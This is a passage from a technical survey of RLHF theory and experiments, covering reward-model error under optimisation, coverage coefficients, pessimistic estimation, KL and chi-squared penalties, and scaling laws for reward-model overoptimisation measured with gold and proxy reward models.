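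The standard results assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. Developers often train a policy on one batch of labels and then collect the next batch on that policy's responses, so chance errors in the first batch affect which responses are compared in the second. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference as largely an open problem under adaptive collection, uneven prompts and differing annotators.

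## What theory says about the policy trained on that reward

Because a policy favours responses with high scores, the ones it chooses are overrated on average, even if the reward model is right on average across all responses. The amount of harm depends mainly on whether the reward model makes much larger errors on some responses than on others.

### When every response has the same size of error

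Suppose the true rewards of a model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 responses averages about 3.6.

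True rewards account for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores. A response with score $s$ therefore has an expected true reward of $0.8s$, which is about 2.9 for the chosen response. With a perfect reward model, the expected true reward would have been 3.24, so the errors reduce it by 0.34. The chosen response's score is also 0.72 higher than its expected true reward.

Drawing more responses always helps in this setting. The true reward of the chosen response is 0.89 times the expected maximum of the standard normal draws, which grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Doubling the errors to 1 would lower the true reward at 1,000 draws to 2.3, but it would still rise with every further draw. Independent errors of equal size therefore reduce the gain in true reward from optimisation but never cause overoptimisation, where raising the learned reward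 further lowers the true one.

### When rare responses have larger errors

In practice, errors are unlikely to be the same size for all responses. If one kind of response had 1/36 as many labels as another, its errors would be about six times as large. Suppose, then, that 1% of responses are unusual in some way and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. Their true rewards average −1, with the same standard deviation of 1. The other 99% are as before.

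| Responses drawn | True reward of the chosen one, all errors 0.5 | True reward of the chosen one, with 1% odd responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

The odd responses raise the root-mean-square error of the reward model only from 0.50 to 0.58, which a test on held-out responses might barely register. But with 10,000 draws there are about 100 odd responses, and one of them nearly always has the highest score. (With normal errors the true reward eventually creeps up again, to about 0.2 at a million draws, because an extremely high score is some evidence of quality even for an odd response.)

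There is a general limit on how far selection can enlarge the error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive it by writing the average error on a policy's responses as a reweighted average over the responses in the preference data. Let $e$ be the error in a response's score, and suppose that the labelled responses came from the reference policy and that the prompts come from the same source. Then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

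$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ measures how well the labelled responses represent those that the policy produces. It equals 1 when the policy is the reference policy, and it is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

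For the best of $k$ draws, $C^\pi$ is $k^2/(2k-1)$, or about $k/2$. With 1,000 draws it is about 500, so the average error on the chosen responses could be as much as 22 times the root-mean-square error. In the first example, that upper limit is 11, while the actual average error was 0.72. The inequality must allow for the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated on exactly the responses the policy chooses.

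The same policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 5.9. KL divergence grows logarithmically with the number of draws, while the coverage coefficient grows linearly. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still be poorly covered.

### Four responses and one misleading label

Zhu and colleagues formalized this problem as a theorem about the maximum-likelihood estimate. Their example has one prompt and four possible responses. The reward is a weighted sum of features, two of which matter here. The first has a true weight of −1 and the second 0.1.

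| Response | Features present | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | first and second | −0.9 |
| B | first | −1.0 |
| C | neither | 0 |
| D | second | 0.1 |

D is the best response. The dataset contains $n-1$ labels comparing A with B and one label comparing B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the data determine that feature's weight well. Only the label comparing B with C provides information about the first feature.

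C is better than B by 1, so raters prefer C 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, the single label favours B, and the fitted reward gives the first feature a positive weight. A and B have this feature and C and D don't, so a policy that picks the highest score picks A or B. Either choice loses at least 1 compared with D. The expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27, and collecting more labels on A and B doesn't reduce it.

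The theorem gives a lower figure, an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The published proof multiplies 0.26 by a further probability of 0.5. It also uses a concentration step, which needs more than 500 labels, to rule out results on A and B so lopsided that the limit on weight size would distort the estimate of the first weight. Such results are rare even in small samples, so the conclusion also holds with fewer labels.

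The example depends on an unusual way of collecting data, in which the decisive pair gets one label however large the dataset is. If that pair got a fixed share of the labels, even 1%, the plain estimate would eventually be right. The theorem shows that no sample size is large enough for every way of spreading the labels over the pairs. This is a realistic concern for language models, because a bigger dataset from the same sources may still contain almost nothing about the responses that optimisation leads to.

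### Scoring responses by the low end of the interval

Pessimism means scoring a response by the low end of its confidence interval, so that a policy doesn't favour a response just because its score is uncertain. In the example with 1% odd responses, subtracting two standard deviations of error would take 6 points off each odd response and 1 point off each of the others. The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses would then have a true reward of about 3.3 instead of −0.2. Pessimism requires knowing which responses have the large errors.

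For a linear reward, the error bound from the previous section (Lemma 3.1 in the paper by Zhu and colleagues) supplies that knowledge. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\eta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weights within the bound's distance, $f$, of $\hat\eta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ this set contains the true weights.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it.
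4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Step 3 has a closed form. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ chooses, the lowest value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\cdot\hat\eta\;-\;f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's features move away from the differences between the responses that were compared. The vector $v$ is a fixed reference point, needed because labels carry information only about differences. Without it, a feature that every response shares would look completely unknown and could make the penalty enormous. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

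If C is the reference point in the four-response example, its value is exactly 0. The intervals for A and B contain their true values, so their low ends are at most −0.9 and −1, respectively. The algorithm therefore chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1. With ordinary 95% intervals, the low end for D has an even chance of being above 0 only after about 1,500 labels.

The general guarantee, Theorem 3.2, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

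$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|.$$

The first factor is the error bound from Lemma 3.1. The second is the coverage term, which involves only the best policy $\pi^*$. This is because the chosen policy's true reward is at least the low end of its confidence interval, and that low end is at least as high as the low end of the best policy's interval. The loss therefore can't exceed the distance between the best policy's true reward and the low end of the best policy's interval. With the plain estimate, the bound also includes the error on the chosen policy, which could be any policy.

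In the example, the coverage term is about 1 for D and about $\sqrt n$ for A. The first factor shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so as labels accumulate, the penalty on D vanishes while the penalty on A stays roughly constant. The guarantee also holds if any other policy replaces $\pi^*$, so even when the data cover the best responses badly, the algorithm does nearly as well as the best policy that they cover well.

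Pessimism can't make up for missing information. Theorem 3.10 shows that every method, pessimistic or not, has a loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ, provided $n$ is large enough. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the labels needed to reach the same loss. The proof uses $d/3$ separate prompts, each with two good responses whose rewards differ by a small amount in an unknown direction. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the labels involve the first response. With Λ = 10 and 1,000 labels per prompt, that response appears in 20 comparisons, so its estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.45, and no method could reliably tell which response is better if their rewards differ by much less than that. The upper and lower bounds depend on $n$, $d$ and Λ in the same way, so pessimism is as good as any method in the worst case, apart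 from constants and the factor for the range of rewards.

The algorithm relies on fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work directly with a neural network. Developers can approximate it, for instance by training several reward models and lowering the score where they disagree.

### When the best response is clearly better

Square-root rates describe the worst case, and for many choices the expected loss falls faster. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority of $n$ labels favours B with probability at most $e^{-n/50}$. With 1,000 labels, this bound is about two in a billion, so the expected loss is practically zero even though the estimated reward gap still has a standard error of 0.06.

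Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, extended this to linear rewards with many prompts and responses. Their method estimates the reward gap between two responses by taking a weighted combination of the log-odds from the pairs that raters compared. It chooses the weights separately for each gap to minimise a measure of the estimate's variance. The expected loss is then at most of order $e^{-cn/H}$, where $c$ is a constant and $H$ measures how hard the problem is. $H$ is larger when the best response is only slightly better than the alternatives. Chen and Tan also proved a lower bound with the same $n/H$ in the exponent, so no method can make the expected loss shrink fundamentally faster.

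The exponential rate and the square-root rate are compatible because a worst-case bound lets the gap depend on $n$. For one pair with a reward gap Δ, the expected loss is roughly Δ times the chance of choosing wrongly. This product is small when the gap is large, because a mistake is very unlikely, and also when the gap is tiny, because a mistake loses little reward. It is largest when Δ is about $1.5/\sqrt n$, where it is about $0.34/\sqrt n$. At 1,000 labels, the largest expected loss is about 0.01, for a pair with a gap of about 0.05.

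Chen and Tan's result requires that every prompt have a unique best response and that each pair keep a fixed share of the labels as the dataset grows. The four-response example breaks the second condition. The label on B and C is only $1/n$ of the data, so the variance measure for anything that depends on the first feature grows in proportion to $n$, which cancels the benefit of more labels. Chen and Tan also prove that if the comparisons never contrast some feature, no method can bring the loss to zero on every problem.

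The exponential rate is probably of limited use for language models. A prompt has a vast number of possible responses, including many that differ from the best one by only a word. The smallest gap is therefore close to zero, and $H$ is very large. The result is more relevant to a choice among a few quite different responses.

### When the target includes the KL penalty

The results so far measure loss in true reward. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, instead evaluated policies by the KL-penalised objective that developers usually train on, with the true reward in place of the learned one. They found that pessimism is unnecessary under this measure. The policy that is optimal under the plain reward estimate comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value after a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with a worst-case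 rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$ without the penalty.

The penalty helps by limiting how far a policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function makes each response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so the responses it produces can't be arbitrarily rare in the data.

Second, the optimal policy changes gradually with the reward instead of jumping from one response to another. If $\pi^*_\beta$ maximises the penalised objective $J_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$ is any other policy,

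$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

For policies that are close together, this divergence is proportional to the square of the error in the reward. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1, an estimated reward gap of 0.2 makes the policy choose one of them 55% of the time, for a loss of 0.005. Halving the gap to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.00125. The squared error shrinks like $1/n$, so the loss does too.

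The constants matter a great deal here. The theorem for the Bradley–Terry model asks for

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares the labelled pairs with pairs drawn from the reference policy, so it is 1 when the labelled responses came from that policy. With $C=1$, about 1,100 candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the requirement is 120,000 labels for β = 1, 1.8 billion for β = 0.2 and 79 trillion for β = 0.1. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, and the true requirement could be far lower. But the theorem gives no useful assurance when the penalty is weak compared with the range of rewards.

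Wu and colleagues also simulated an online version, in which new labels arrive as the policy improves, with six responses, linear rewards and β = 1. The plain estimate led to a slightly higher total loss than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, and the loss grew at a similar rate. Because β = 1 is a strong penalty, the simulation doesn't test the case where the guarantee is weakest.

### Why the KL penalty may be too weak

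A common argument for the KL penalty, repeated in the survey by Liu and colleagues, is that it keeps the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Zhu and colleagues offered their analysis of pessimism as a theoretical reason for such penalties. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is poor at preventing this exploitation. They judge a policy by its true reward, without subtracting a penalty.

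Their simplest example again has one prompt and four responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives a standard answer with a true reward of 0.5. It gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and one has a true reward of 1 while the other has 0. The rest of the time, it gives a filler answer with a true reward of 0. The reward model captures all of this except which rare answer is the good one.

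With $n$ labelled pairs drawn from the reference policy, there is about a 13.5% chance that none contains either rare answer. The labels are then equally consistent with both possibilities, so the fitted reward may be the wrong one. No method can be expected to find the good rare answer from such data, but a sensible one should still give the standard answer. The table compares the KL penalty with the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose in this unlucky case, with $n$ = 1,000. Losses are relative to always giving the standard answer.

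| β | KL penalty: chance of the bad rare answer | KL penalty: loss | Proposed penalty: chance of the bad rare answer | Proposed penalty: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

The proposed penalty adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The added term grows with the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. The average ratio is the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, which limits how much selection can enlarge the reward model's error. Penalizing $C^\pi$ therefore approximately penalizes uncertainty in the policy's reward, which makes the penalty a form of pessimism that needs no explicit confidence intervals.

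The difference is greatest for small β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is 485 million times at β = 0.05. With the chi-squared term, the limit is roughly $1+1/\beta$, or 21. When β is too large, the stronger penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference policy, so it gives the filler answer too often, as the last row of the table shows.

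The KL penalty can still work in this example if β is chosen well. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss stays large for every β up to $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.07 here, but a β of about 0.145 would reduce the loss to 0.03. A more elaborate construction in their appendix extends the failure to every β.

Their results also apply to DPO, because with a matching family of policies, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and then returning the KL-penalised policy for that reward. DPO's guarantee on true reward therefore depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could produce. This condition is demanding because a small β allows policies with exponentially large coefficients, and raising β to exclude them keeps the policy from improving much.

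Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z$ the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their method, χPO, uses $z+\log z$, and it also clips extreme reward differences. For a suitable β, its loss relative to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest true reward, $V$ limits the reward differences implied by the policies, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family, which must include the optimal one under the new penalty. As in Theorem 3.2, only the coverage of the comparison policy matters, but this result doesn't need linear rewards. But the best β depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know, and choosing β without it replaces the square root of $C^{\pi^*}$ in the bound with $C^{\pi^*}$ itself. For a large network, $\log|\Pi|$ is also far too large to yield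 a realistic number of labels, as was the earlier count of possible weight settings.

The example may also explain why researchers have seen DPO training lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. At β = 0.05 in the table, the standard answer falls from 50% to 4% and the filler answer almost disappears. These are the only answers in the labelled data, and the probability they lost has gone to an answer that was never compared with any other.

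The guarantees differ in what they count as loss and in what the labels have to cover:

| Result | Loss measured in | What the labels must cover | Loss after n labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, plain estimate | True reward | Covering the best response is not enough | Can stay above 0.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic estimate | True reward, linear | The best policy | Order 1/√n |
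| Chen and Tan | True reward, linear | All relevant feature differences, in fixed shares | Exponentially small, at a rate set by the gaps |
| Wu and colleagues | True reward minus KL penalty | The reference policy | Order 1/n, times a factor exponential in 1/β |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | True reward | The comparison policy | Order 1/√n |

The positive result for the plain estimate and the negative result for the KL penalty can both hold for the same example. In the problem with the two rare answers, the labelled responses come from the reference policy and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem by Wu and colleagues applies. If β stays fixed while $n$ grows, the probability of the bad rare answer goes to zero and the policy approaches the best one under the penalised objective. But with β = 1, that policy gives the standard answer only 62% of the time, and its true reward is 0.19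 below the best achievable. Reducing β to recover this loss makes the exponential factor in the guarantee grow. At β = $1/(2\log n)$, the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ equals $n^4$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The relevant result therefore depends on why the developer uses the penalty. A developer who wants the policy to stay near the reference policy for its own sake, perhaps to keep its writing varied and fluent, can treat the penalised objective as the goal. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, the goal is true reward, and the results on coverage apply.

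### Prompts are a sample too

A policy can also do badly because its training prompts were an unlucky sample. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, isolated this source of error by assuming that the true reward of every response is known. They also assumed that the reward is linear in the features, and studied how well a policy trained on $n$ prompts does on new ones under the KL-penalised objective. The loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, and the rate doesn't worsen as the number of features grows.

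This requires the training prompts to cover nearly all the relevant features, with the uncovered part of a response's features shrinking at least as fast as $1/n$. The result also applies to partly optimised policies. To keep the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, the proof needs about $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent on the full set of prompts, or $n^4$ steps that use one prompt each. Because $n$ counts prompts and the rewards contain no error, the bound can't be used to decide how many preference labels to collect.

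Tang and colleagues include the reward model's error in their bound on the difference between the penalised objective as measured in training, on $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, and its true value. One part of the bound comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. A second comes from clipping, the common practice of capping the log-probability ratios in the KL penalty at a threshold τ. The third is the reward model's root-mean-square error multiplied by $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. When labelling and training use different prompts, this multiplier is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy.

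For a policy fixed in advance and rewards between 0 and 1, the first part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\,\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)(1+2\beta\tau).$$

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the part of Tang and colleagues' bound that depends on the number of prompts is 0.04. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and a policy with $C^\pi=9$ would add at most 0.3. Generating responses to more prompts would reduce only the first part. To reduce the second, developers need a more accurate reward model or preference labels on responses closer to those the policy now produces. Tang and colleagues don't derive how many labels that would take, because their bound uses the reward model's error, not the size of the preference dataset.

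## Experiments with a simulated labeller

The bounds in the previous section depend on the true reward of a policy's responses, which researchers cannot observe directly when the labels come from people. They can only estimate it by collecting more labels, and they need about 18,400 to estimate a single point on a curve to within 1 percentage point.

A simulated labeller avoids this cost. The researcher takes a large reward model already trained on human labels, freezes it, and treats its scores as the true reward. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, is trained on those labels. The researcher then optimises against the proxy and can score the resulting responses with both models at every stage, which gives both the learned reward and the true reward.

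### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, was the first systematic study of this kind. The team used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning.

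With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β take different values for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the reward climbs and β how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

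Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, a KL divergence of about 6. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws, a KL divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward began to fall later.

Independent normal errors of equal size never cause a downturn, so the proxies' errors must have been worse on the responses that strong optimisation reaches. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy will reward length even where extra length no longer helps.

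One of the sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 draws, it was a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores for single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but this example fairly illustrates overoptimisation, in which selecting harder for the proxy score lowers the gold score.

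Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it, so a KL budget that works for one method doesn't work for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits Huang and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty is a weak safeguard against errors in the reward model.

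Later work found the same pattern with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a version with 46,000 prompts, a 7B gold model and, in one condition, 25% of the labels flipped at random. With the flipped labels and a single proxy, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also lowered the gold reward considerably. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods as well, though these have no separate reward model.

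### Two thousand comparisons, and then more

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance, whatever their size. They then checked whether the small datasets had failed only because training on them was so short:

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement over guessing |
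|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training for three extra passes over the same comparisons hardly changed the loss and did not change the gold reward after optimisation. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved both, because the small datasets lacked information that repetition can't supply.

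The 2,000 threshold is probably specific to these models and this training recipe. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't get past it much sooner, and noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding. They picked 2,000 and 8,000 to lie on either side of the jump, so the table shows the value of extra data where it was greatest.

The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy but much less regularly with the number of comparisons, so the experiments produced no clean law for dataset size. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through a bigger model or more data.

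Their formula predicts how collecting labels in stages would affect the gold reward. Suppose a team splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. But keeping α and β the same presumably takes about as much data at every stage as at the first, so the gain would require more labels in total. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

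### How much gain M comparisons can support

Four years later, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law for dataset size from a very simple model, then tested it with a gold reward model.

In their model there is a large universe of possible responses. Each has its own reward, an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The dataset contains labels on $M$ pairs, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. The policy sees the labels and a prompt and picks a suitable response. Its KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores rewards can be at most $K$ on average. (The setup is close to one in which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*,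 proved that limiting optimisation by the right amount gives good outcomes.)

Let Δ be the expected reward of the policy's choice minus μ. Aouad and colleagues proved that every such policy satisfies

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof is short and treats the two limits separately.

For the KL limit, start with the reference policy. It ignores rewards, so the reward $R$ of its choice is an ordinary normal draw. A standard inequality says that moving from one distribution to another with KL divergence $K$ can raise the average of any quantity $f$ to at most $K+\log\mathbb{E}_0[e^f]$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the original distribution. Take $f=t(R-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For a normal draw, the logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so

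$$t\Delta\le K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data limit, notice that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those earns μ on average. Of the compared responses, at most about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than take the best one. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Then

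$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\;\le\;(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2},$$

because the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The second half of the proof assumes that the policy has perfect information about every response that appears in a comparison. It therefore doesn't use the labels' values, and the bound is the same whether the labels are noisy or perfect.

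Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get close to this limit. Their policy ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair once, which takes $M$ comparisons. It then draws about $e^K$ of those that suit the prompt and picks the highest ranked. For large $K$ and $M$, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins, and the loss from misranking vanishes as $M$ grows. The square root inside the logarithm halves $\log M$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2 at most. With 300,000 comparisons, the policy ranks 774 responses, while the upper bound allows for knowledge of up to 600,000.

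### Setting the KL budget by dataset size

The two limits meet when $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, which is where Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL budget. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly $\log n-1$, so the rule allows the number of draws to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify ten times as many draws, which raises the allowable KL divergence by 2.3. The rule doesn't give a starting point, because $p$ is unknown for real prompts. A developer would have to find the peak by experiment at one dataset size and extrapolate from there. Even the increase of 2.3 is doubtful for reinforcement learning, which uses KL divergence very differently.

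The theorem also doesn't produce the downturn that the rule is meant to avoid. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected reward given the labels, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. With this proxy, any policy's expected learned reward equals its expected true reward, so a bigger KL budget can never do harm, and the gain levels off. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured turn down because real proxies give some responses high scores that the labels don't justify.

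### The experiment with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each with a 4B model, and paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In a noisy condition, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the gold scores, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones.

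To measure the gain, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They repeated this with a second method, which reweights the same 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores and so imitates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Then they fitted a curve of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to the results from ten dataset sizes, with four choices of $f$. The table gives the share of variance that each choice explained in some of the conditions:

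| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence favouring $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. For the 0.6B proxy, the two fits are statistically indistinguishable, with $\log M$ fitting slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better.

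The two formulas would be hard to tell apart in any experiment of this size. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range its square root is almost linear in log M (squared correlation of 0.998 across ten evenly spaced points). The formulas diverge noticeably only over a much wider range of dataset sizes.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would multiply it by

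$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.6}{6.4}}\approx 1.40.$$

So 500 times the data would raise the gain by about 40%. A second increase of 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons, and doubling the dataset from 300,000 would add less than 3%. These numbers come from the pure law, but the fitted curves have a free constant $a$, so the measured rise could be larger or smaller than 40%.

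There are reasons to doubt that the simple model explains the fit. In the model, one response's reward carries no information about another's. In the experiment, the policy chose among new responses to new prompts, none of which had appeared in a comparison, so the model, taken literally, implies that the labels should have been useless. They helped because the proxies generalised through features of the text. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough stand-in for this generalisation, but both high and low values of $p$ cause problems. The experiment stopped at 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of about 8. If $p$ were close to 1, the data limit would pass that figure at about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound would be flat from there on. For the data limit to apply all the way to 300,000 comparisons, $p$ would have to be below about 0.005, but at 0.005 the bound doubles over the range of the experiment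 instead of rising by 40%.

A more ordinary explanation for much of the growth is that the proxies made smaller errors when they were trained on more data. Part of this improvement may come from additional prompts rather than additional labels. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. It is unclear whether 300,000 comparisons spread over 300,000 prompts would follow the same curve.

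### Why the error can shrink fast while the gain grows slowly

A 40% gain from 500 times the data can be consistent with the earlier result that sampling error in the reward falls like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. By that rule, 500 times the data should divide the error by about 22. But the rule describes how accurately the labels determine the reward, while the 40% gain is the improvement in the policy's responses.

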